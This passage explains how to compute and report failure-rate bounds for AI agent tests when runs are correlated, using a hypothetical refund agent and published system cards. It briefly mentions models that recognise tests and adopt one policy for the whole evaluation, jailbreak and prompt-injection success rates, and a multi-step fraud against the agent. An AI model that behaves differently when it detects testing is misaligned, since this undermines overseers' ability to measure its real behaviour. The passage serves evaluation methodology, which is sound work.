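For given p and ρ, no other pattern gives a higher probability than the two-group pattern. The proof compares the curve (1 − q)^m with the parabola that meets it at q = 0 and touches it at q = h. For m of three or more, the curve never rises above the parabola, so a pattern's average on the curve cannot exceed its average on the parabola. The parabola's average depends only on the mean and variance of q, which p and ρ fix, so it is the same for every pattern. The two-group pattern reaches this limit because it uses only q = 0 and q = h, where the curve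 and parabola meet.

The testers can therefore calculate a bound that holds for every pattern with a given ρ. The table compares it with the other three.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial model | Worst pattern for this ρ | Each case counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
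| 0.9 | 8.7% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The effective-size rule is slightly cautious here, because its bound is never below the worst-pattern bound. The choice of ρ affects the bound more. The worst-pattern bound rises from 2.7% to 7.8% as ρ increases from 0.25 to 0.81, the range that Gan and colleagues measured for task success.

### Counting each case once

The bound in the last column needs no value of ρ. If all ten runs of a case are clean, then its first run is clean. The first run of a randomly drawn case passes with probability 1 − p, so

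P(case clean) ≤ 1 − p.

If the testers drew the 30 cases independently, the chance that all of them are clean is at most (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 9.5%, the ordinary zero-failure bound for 30 trials. The bound holds however the runs within a case depend on one another, as long as the first run begins as it would in use. The runs could be exact copies, or the agent could remember its earlier attempts.

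The cases needn't be equally difficult either. If they are drawn at random, as in Ashmore's urn, only their average chance of failure matters. Differences between real test items, which lead Ivrissimtzis and colleagues to treat the zero-failure formula as a rule of thumb, therefore don't invalidate it under random drawing.

The proof requires the cases to be independent draws from the intended use. Variations on a single written case don't meet this requirement. A cause that affects every case at once also breaks the assumption. Kaur describes a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. The test then provides no more information than that one policy can, however many prompts it contains.

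For many purposes, 9.5% will seem too high to be useful. Gan and colleagues dismiss counting one run per task for this reason, because with it they could not approve automatic grading in any of their seven collections. That result is partly due to their procedure, which tries 40 cut-off scores for the judge and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Each cut-off then needs at least 64 tasks without an error to show an error rate below 10%, and four of the seven collections had 32 or fewer tasks. A tester who makes a single claim needs 29 error-free tasks. Gan and colleagues also tried applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average result of each task, which likewise works under any dependence within tasks. For the refund agent, this gives a bound of 22%, because the inequality does not account for the lack of spread in a clean record.

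The nominal bound of 0.99% is correct for the average failure rate over these 30 cases alone. For that claim, the runs are independent if each starts afresh, even though the cases have different failure rates. For a given average rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in all 300 runs is highest when every case has the same rate, and it is then (1 − p)^300. Differences between the cases' rates therefore cannot raise the bound above 0.99%.

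### Doubting independence

So far the testers have had to either assume a value of ρ or allow any dependence within cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let an assessor express partial doubt about independence. Their method is Bayesian, so it gives the probability that a claim is true given the test results. The assessor states a few beliefs instead of a complete prior, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

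Their model follows a sequence of runs with two unknown numbers. One is the failure rate x, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the runs are independent and the chance of a clean record is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, and the chance is 1 − x for any n.

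The assessor states four beliefs before the test:

- the lowest failure rate that is possible at all, which may be zero
- the probability θ that the system meets a demanding target ε
- the probability that successive runs are negatively correlated
- the probability φ that successive runs are positively correlated

The assessor then asks how confident to be, after n clean runs, that the failure rate is below a required bound b, which is less strict than ε. Negative correlation makes almost no difference when there are no failures, so it can be left out here. The least favourable prior then puts good systems exactly at the target ε and bad ones just above b. It also assigns all the belief in positive correlation to bad systems, and makes that correlation perfect. The lowest confidence is

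θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

Suppose the refund testers are 75% sure beforehand that the agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs, see a 5% chance that the runs are positively correlated, and want to claim a failure rate below 1%. After 300 clean runs, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is 90.4%, compared with 97.8% if they had assumed independence. This lowest confidence peaks at 90.5% after about 360 clean runs, then falls to 84.8% after 1,000 and 43% after 3,000.

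More clean runs reduce confidence because of the last term in the formula. An agent that just meets the 0.1% target has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent runs. A bad agent in a perfectly correlated test has a 99% chance, because its 3,000 runs amount to one. As the clean record grows, a bad agent with correlated runs therefore becomes a more likely explanation relative to a good agent with independent runs. Salako and Zhao describe realistic ways this correlation could arise, such as inputs that all happen to be easy, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the system fails, or an oracle that misses failures.

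### How far the pessimism depends on the prior

The fall in confidence depends on two features of the least favourable prior, and changing either one removes much of the fall. First, under this prior, no good agent is better than the 0.1% target. If the testers instead give a 75% probability to an agent that never makes this kind of payment, so that ε is zero, any number of clean runs is consistent with a perfect agent. Confidence then rises towards θ/[θ + φ(1 − b)], here 93.8%, and stays there. Salako and Zhao consider this assumption reasonable for a reactor protection system simple enough to be free of faults. They don't extend it to self-driving cars, whose machine-learning components are never perfect, and a language-model agent is more like a self-driving car.

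Second, the prior allows correlation only for bad agents. A faulty grader, for example, would hide the failures of good and bad agents alike, so it may be more natural to give perfect correlation the same 5% probability for both. With that change alone, confidence falls back towards the testers' initial 75% rather than towards zero. The table shows the refund testers' confidence that the failure rate is below 1% under each version.

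| Clean runs | Independence assumed | Least favourable prior | Agent may be faultless | Same doubt for good and bad agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.8% | 90.4% | 92.7% | 95.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84.8% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 93.8% | 75.2% |

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the same two researchers let the assessor specify a more detailed prior on the failure rate, a full continuous distribution that includes rates far below the target. They prove that the lowest confidence still tends to zero whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, because the worst case assigns that correlation to bad systems. In their examples, the lowest confidence stays close to the result for independent tests for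 longer when the assessor starts with more confidence in the system.

The result depends heavily on the size of the doubt. If the refund testers reduce φ from 5% to 1%, their lowest confidence after 300 runs rises from 90.4% to 96.2%. Salako and Zhao give a more extreme example with 100,000 clean runs and a target of one failure in 100,000. Under independence, the upper bound at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. A belief of just 0.35% that the runs are positively correlated raises it to 10%. The bound jumps this much because a bad system whose runs are perfectly correlated passes them all with probability 1 − b, which stays close to 1 until b is large. Few assessors could say whether their doubt is 0.1% or 0.35%, so a bound this sensitive is hard to defend as a measurement.

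The fall to zero therefore results from looking for the least favourable prior. But with a 5% doubt, confidence never exceeds about 97% in any of the three versions, however many runs the agent passes. To raise that limit, the testers have to reduce the doubt by drawing requests from the log and planting failures to check the grader.

The model is less suitable for calculating the refund agent's bound because it links each run only to the one before it, whereas ten runs of the same refund case resemble one another whatever their order. Drawing the cases independently also rules out perfect correlation across them, unless something such as the grader or the simulated shop affects them all.

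### Why early failures can help

If runs were perfectly correlated, the agent would pass them all or fail them all, so early failures followed by passes rule out perfect correlation. That possibility limits confidence in a record without failures, because a bad agent could pass every run. Once it is ruled out, the least favourable prior has to assume a weaker correlation, under which a bad agent would eventually fail again. Confidence can therefore approach 100% after enough further clean runs.

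Salako and Zhao give the example of self-driving cars that must have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. If no fatal event occurs, doubt about independence eventually undermines confidence that the cars meet this limit. If a few occur, confidence can approach certainty, but each additional event greatly increases the mileage needed, and consecutive events increase it further.

Failures don't help if they are all isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as large as the belief in a good system. The lowest confidence is then zero after any number of runs, because the assessor's stated beliefs permit a prior in which every good system is perfectly correlated. Such a system couldn't have produced a mixture of failures and passes, so the record rules out every good system under that prior. The zero is another result of the extreme prior, not evidence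 about real agents.

For the refund agent, an unauthorised payment would prove that the test can record one, but it would also raise the nominal bound from 0.99% to 1.57%. The developers would presumably repair the fault, and the testers would then have a new agent with no runs. Salako and Zhao describe the same practice for reactor protection systems, where engineers take a failed system offline, fix it and begin a new sequence of tests. The agent's minor failures show only that the test records wrong reason codes. It might still miss a critical failure such as an unauthorised payment.

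### When the test finds failures

For failures that the retailer can tolerate, the testers can estimate ρ from the results. Suppose, as before, that the agent had six minor failures in 300 runs. If they fell on six different cases, the estimated ρ is about zero, and the Clopper–Pearson bound of 3.9% still applies. If all six fell on one case, the estimate is 0.55 and the design effect is about six. The testers can then divide the runs and the failures by six, which gives one failure in 50 and a bound of 9.1%. Because six failures give only a rough estimate of ρ, the testers should also calculate the bound with higher values.

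Counting each case once gives an upper bound on p without requiring ρ. The share of cases that fail at least once in ten runs can't be smaller than p, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on p. With one failing case out of 30, the bound is 14.9%, and with six it is 35.7%. The second bound is loose for an agent that failed only 2% of its runs, because a case that failed once counts as much as one that failed ten times.

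Testers could also decide beforehand to count only the first run of each case. That gives 30 independent trials and a valid Clopper–Pearson bound, but it discards 270 runs. They might also end up reporting no failures in the first runs while knowing that a case failed on its fourth run, which few readers would accept. If testers expect occasional failures, it is better to plan for them. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that a test can allow a fixed number of failures with a moderate increase in cases. Showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 cases with no failures, or 46 cases with one failure allowed.

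Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model that jointly estimates p and how strongly results within a group are correlated. They tested it on simulated data with between 2 and 60 groups of five questions each. When there were few groups, ordinary and clustered normal intervals both contained the true value less often than their stated level, while the Bayesian intervals came close to it. However, the simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true values from the prior that the method assumes.

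For the refund agent's 300 passes and no failures, this model gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 6%. That figure depends heavily on the prior for ρ, which has a median of 0.59, because the passes contain so little information about ρ. The model is more useful when the test has recorded a reasonable number of failures on different cases, because the data then have more influence on the result.

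### Tests with few families

The 9.5% bound is calculated as if the 30 refund cases were drawn independently, but the testers sorted them into ten families. If cases in the same family may be correlated, the proof applies to families instead of cases. A family can be clean only if its first run is clean, so ten independently drawn families give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%.

The bound is almost uninformative when there are very few families. The three disputed claims form one family, so they count as one clean trial, which gives an upper bound of 95%. Treating them as three independent cases lowers the bound to 63%, and treating them as 30 independent runs lowers it to 9.5%. The testers most expect a critical failure in the disputed claims, and the bound for those claims depends almost entirely on what the testers assume about correlation.

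As Qiu notes, corrected clustered standard errors and more elaborate bootstraps still rely on the groups in the sample, so they don't avoid this problem. The refund testers could instead estimate the correlations from earlier versions of the agent. If the correlation is 0.5 between runs of the same case and 0.2 between cases in the same family, the effective sample size is 32 and the bound is about 9%. This is much lower than 25.9%, but it is reliable only if the two correlation estimates are accurate.

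### Choosing a bound

The testers should choose the method before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever bound meets the tolerance. The choice depends on what they want to claim and what they know about the failure.

The 0.99% bound is correct if the claim covers only the 30 cases in the test. For refund requests in general, the calculation should start by counting each independently drawn unit once. This gives a bound of 9.5% if the cases were drawn independently, and 25.9% if only the families of cases were.

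The testers can justify a lower figure with evidence of how often the same kind of failure recurs on the same case, for example from earlier versions or blocked payments. They should then take ρ from the high end of the range that evidence supports and use the worst pattern for that ρ. The effective sample size is a quick substitute and, for this test, gives a slightly higher bound. The beta-binomial model suits planning and comparison, but the testers should use it for the published bound only if past failures were spread over cases as the model assumes.

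The refund testers have no such evidence for unauthorised payments. They also cannot easily defend treating the 30 cases as independent draws, because they wrote three from each template. Under this rule, their 300 clean runs support a bound of 25.9%, and even that assumes the ten templates are a fair sample of the requests the agent will receive.

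## Judging what a result allows one to claim

The 25.9% bound counts each family of refund cases once, but it doesn't account for disputed claims being twice as common in use as in the test. It also assumes that the testers would have noticed every unauthorised payment. Before the testers claim anything about the agent in use, they have to correct for related cases, the different mix of claims and missed payments in one calculation.

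### The combined bound for the refund agent

Every row of the table after the first gives routine requests a weight of 80% and disputed claims a weight of 20%. The last column divides each bound by 0.8 to adjust for testers who detect 80% of critical failures.

| How the calculation treats the 300 clean runs | All failures detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, unweighted (the nominal bound) | 0.99% | 1.24% |
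| Independent runs | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.5 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Worst pattern for ρ = 0.5 | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| Each case counted once | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Each family counted once | 28.6% | 35.7% |

To calculate the 12.8%, the testers treat the record as 27 clean routine cases and three clean disputed ones. With failure rates p₁ on routine requests and p₂ on disputed claims, they look for the largest value of 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₂ for which

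(1 − p₁)^27 × (1 − p₂)^3 ≥ 0.05.

Raising either rate increases the overall failure rate but makes the clean record less likely. A small rise in p₁ adds 0.8 times that rise to the overall rate and lowers the logarithm of the record's probability by 27/(1 − p₁) times the rise. For p₂ the factors are 0.2 and 3/(1 − p₂). At the maximum the two rates must offer the same gain for the same loss, because otherwise the testers could raise one, lower the other and get a higher total. Therefore

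0.8(1 − p₁)/27 = 0.2(1 − p₂)/3,

which means that 1 − p₁ is 2.25 times 1 − p₂. Putting this into the condition above gives p₁ = 1.9% and p₂ = 56.4%, and the overall rate is 0.8 × 1.9% + 0.2 × 56.4% = 12.8%. Disputed claims contribute 11.3 of the 12.8 percentage points, although they make up only a fifth of requests.

Dividing by 0.8 is correct only if the testers know the detection rate and it is the same for both kinds of request. Suppose they detect 95% of failures on routine requests but only 50% on disputed claims. Their average detection rate in use is 86%, which is better than 80%, yet the bound with each case counted once rises from 16.0% to 22.8%. An agent could fail on every disputed claim, and the testers could still plausibly detect no failures in three disputed cases. They should therefore plant many of their deliberate failures among the disputed claims.

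### Which further tests would lower it most

More runs of the same 30 cases would leave the 12.8% unchanged, because each case already counts only once. Adding four new routine cases would lower it to 12.6%, and further routine cases would barely lower it more. Adding four new disputed claims instead, drawn independently from the log, would lower it to 8.4%. Further disputed claims would then barely help, because 27 clean routine cases are still consistent with a 10.5% failure rate on routine requests, which alone contributes 8.4 points.

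Adding the four disputed claims would lower the bound more than improving detection would. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would lower the bound from 16.0% to 12.8%, while adding the claims would lower it to 10.6% with detection still at 80%.

To claim a much lower failure rate, the testers need more cases of both kinds. The simplest way to get them is to draw requests at random from the log and run each one once. If a program can turn log entries into test cases for £2 each, 300 different requests cost £900, the same as the original test. If those runs showed no failures, the testers could claim an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate, or 1.24% if their checks detect 80% of failures, as long as future requests resemble the log.

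### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before the retailer releases the agent. Kaur approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two failure rates, an unacceptable one, pᵤ, and an acceptable one, pₛ. For n independent clean trials it is

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the agent is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. Suppose the refund testers consider a 1% failure rate unacceptable and a 0.5% rate acceptable, and think the two equally likely beforehand. If their 300 runs are independent, Λ is 0.22 and the odds fall from even to about 1 to 4.5. If the ten runs of each case always agree, the test amounts to 30 trials and Λ is 0.86, so the testers should hardly change their minds.

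The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how small Λ has to be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds that the agent is unacceptable are below 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the result must therefore satisfy

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

A retailer that considers a bad release 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs a Λ of 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials if the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%, with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable one. For the retailer's limit of critical failures in 0.01% of runs, the zero-failure formula gave only 29,956 clean runs. Its figure is lower because the formula only requires that a bad agent would be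 unlikely to produce a clean record. It doesn't account for the fact that an agent with half the failure rate would often fail to produce one too.

Solving for the failure rate instead gives a limit on what testing can show. If testers can afford at most N trials and need a likelihood ratio of τ, a clean record cannot provide enough evidence when the unacceptable rate is below about

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

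where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.0014% for evidence that merely halves the odds, and about 0.009% for evidence that divides them by 100. The 100,000 is Kaur's assumption about what is feasible, so the limit moves with the price of a trial. The choice of r matters less, since even a comparison with an agent that never fails would only halve the limit.

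Kaur's paper, a July 2026 preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. The arithmetic is sound, but the harm rates are assumptions. Nobody knows how common a harm is in a new model before testing it, so a developer who calls a harm common is assuming part of what the test should measure. Testers can avoid this by basing the benchmark's size on the highest harm rate they would tolerate.

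Kaur also compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials, and finds that a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a record with one failure. Both records favour the lower rate, because the two rates predict averages of 5.2 and 2.6 failures. The 1.4 figure therefore doesn't mean that a clean test can cancel out an observed failure.

The same formula applies to red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system and adapt to its replies. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then gives Λ = 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts provide against a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, Λ is 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. The refund testers could find out how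 well their attacks distinguish unacceptable systems from acceptable ones by trying them on both a deliberately flawed agent and a sound one.

### What developers report

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In a preliminary review of nine system cards and technical reports from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact total. None of the nine described how strongly the outcomes were correlated.

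The missing details matter in Anthropic's Claude 2 report, which lists 4 flagged prompts out of 328. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad (0.24% to 1.2%). About half the responses to one flagged prompt were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were ρ = 0.5, the design effect for five responses would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would provide about as much information as 547 independent ones.

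Some of the 2026 cards state such limits more openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on one set of difficult conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, because it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

The same card uses several units. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Other AI models wrote the prompts, so prompts from the same attacker may succeed or fail together, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether the intervals allow for this. In a test with longer conversations, the model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. For indirect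 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the unit is a single query. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If outcomes are independent, an agent that meets 100 such attacks has a 19% chance of giving in at least once. If the same few attacks always succeed, the chance depends on how likely the agent is to meet one of them.

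Readers can't work out how often a model fails from a comparison alone, even one based on many tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To calculate a failure rate, readers would need the number of flagged tasks.

Even when no attack succeeds, the claim a test supports depends on how its cases were chosen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 where no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent draws from the attacks the agent will face, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. If they instead came from 20 templates, and scenarios from the same template always had the same outcome, the bound would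 be 13.9%. Both figures also assume that real attackers use methods similar to those tested. The article summarizes the developer's claim as "nearly immune", which is stronger than the zero can support by itself.

For the same model, The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.13%, if each successful attack worked only once in 15 attempts, to 2.0%, if those attacks worked every time. A user who wants to compare this result with OpenAI's rate per query needs to know roughly where in that range the single-attempt rate falls. The comparison is also limited because the two tests used different attacks.

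The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error. The test therefore couldn't establish which model is better, and it doesn't show that they are equally good. Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. By Kaur's calculation, testers need about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. To bound one model's rate below 1%, they need only 299 prompts, provided that none produces a harmful response.

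If a model recognises a test, all its runs could also depend on one decision about how to behave, and publishing more run counts would not correct for that. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

### From one run to long use

Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that the agent has at least a 95% chance of handling N independent requests without a critical failure. Let p be the highest failure rate per request that meets this target, so that (1 − p)^N = 0.95. To rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence, the retailer needs n independent runs without a critical failure, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing gives n ≈ 58.4 × N, or about 584,000 runs for one month of 10,000 requests.

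This calculation assumes that one request does not affect the next. When attempts build on each other, the answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found for a dangerous four-stage task. Their October 2026 paper uses data from a test by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every stage.

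The 40 failures limit the four success probabilities only in combination. At 97.5% confidence, the evaluators consider every combination for which

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10 ≥ 0.025.

They then look for the most dangerous one, much as the refund testers did for their two failure rates. The chance of passing all four stages in a row, p₁p₂p₃p₄, is highest when each probability is 8.8%, which makes it about 0.006%.

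If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can finish only by succeeding four times in a row. Among B attempts, each at a single stage, there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start. The chance of finishing is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below the paper's limit of 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer raises that number to 185 attempts.

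If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough to finish the task. The chance of finishing is then as high as 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same 40 failures support a claim about only ten attempts. Even a single save point makes a large difference. With one after the second stage, the paper's counting method gives 20 attempts.

These results require the success probability at each stage to stay within its limit whatever has happened before, not just on average. Suppose the agent finds a method that works at every stage in 8.8% of its campaigns and fails throughout the rest. Tests of single stages in fresh sessions would show a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would finish in its first four attempts 8.8% of the time, rather than the 0.006% expected if the stages were independent. This is the same problem as correlated runs, and seeing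 no successes in the tests of each stage doesn't rule it out.

In the refund example, a fraudster might first persuade the agent to accept a false identity, then to change the account that receives refunds, and finally to approve a payment. If the changed account stays on file after the agent refuses the payment, the next attempt starts closer to success. The retailer can prevent this by undoing unapproved changes after every refused claim. Otherwise, testers need to start some runs from partly compromised accounts.

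### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. Some are hard to fill in, such as how often the test would find harm in an acceptable system. The shorter list below is enough for a reader to recalculate the refund agent's bound.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim, definition of failure and tolerated rate, fixed before testing | Irreversible unauthorised payments in at most 0.01% of requests |
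| Numbers of runs, cases and families | 300 runs, 30 cases, 10 families |
| How the testers obtained the cases | Written by the testers, none drawn at random |
| Failures per run and per case, and missing records | No critical failures, no missing records |
| Mix of requests in use and in the test | Disputed claims are 20% of requests and 10% of runs |
| Share of failures detected, and how the testers know | 80%, assumed |
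| Correlation, and where the estimate comes from | Unknown for critical failures |
| Nominal and corrected bounds | 0.99% nominal; 35.7% with families counted once, real usage shares and 80% detection |
| System tested | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and test dates |

The table includes the nominal bound because readers can check it from the counts alone and see how much each later assumption changes it. The 35.7% figure still holds only if the ten families are fair samples of routine requests and disputed claims. Since the testers wrote every case, they should state that condition beside the figure.

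### Supported, unsupported or inconclusive

The evidence from a test is often too weak to show whether an agent meets the required success rate, and a test that must end in a pass or a fail hides this. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after changes, adds an "inconclusive" verdict. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200.

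Bhardwaj's rule assumes independent runs of one scenario, so it doesn't show how the agent would do on other scenarios. The refund testers can use the same three verdicts for wider claims if they calculate the bounds for those claims. A claim about a maximum failure rate is supported if the upper bound is at or below that rate, and unsupported if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

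The same 300 runs can produce all three verdicts, depending on the claim:

- "On these 30 cases, critical failures occur in fewer than 1.5% of runs on average" is supported. The upper bound is 1.24% if the testers detect 80% of failures and each run starts afresh.
- "On these 30 cases, minor failures occur in fewer than 0.5% of runs on average" is unsupported. Six minor failures in 300 runs give a lower bound of 0.87%.
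- "In use, critical failures occur in fewer than 1% of requests" is inconclusive. No observed failure contradicts it, but the upper bound is 35.7%.

The retailer should decide before the test what it will do if the result is inconclusive. For example, it could require staff to approve every payment until the testers have more evidence. If the agent goes into unrestricted use because a deadline has arrived, an inconclusive result has the same effect as a pass.

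### Whether the corrections make testing useless

Such tests can still be worth running, even though these 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 35%. The bound is that high mainly because of how the testers chose their cases. If they had run 300 random requests from the log instead and none had failed, the result could have supported a bound near 1%.

The original test also has some value. An agent that failed on 30% of requests of each kind would pass ten independently drawn families at most 2.8% of the time if the testers detected every failure, and at most 6.4% of the time if they detected 80%. The test can therefore expose a badly flawed agent, so it makes sense to run it before paying for a larger test. If the agent had made an unauthorised payment, the developers could have investigated and repaired the fault even if the case was unrepresentative.

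Correcting for dependence changes some conclusions but not others. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars on Californian roads left autonomous mode per mile between December 2017 and November 2019. For some companies, the counts varied more from month to month than independent events would. Before the correction for this extra variation, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, with an estimated monthly change of −0.021 on a logarithmic scale and a standard error of 0.011. The correction raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. For Cruise and Pony AI, the decline remained clear after correction.

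The objection is stronger for very rare failures. To support the retailer's limit of 0.01% for unauthorised payments, the testers would need 29,956 independent requests without a failure, which would cost about £90,000 even with automatically generated cases and perfect detection. It may be cheaper to take the decision away from the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend sending tool calls through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. If the payment system rejects any refund above the agent's refund limit, the testers can check that rule like ordinary software. They would still have to test for payments within the refund limit that go to the wrong person, but the limit would cap each loss.
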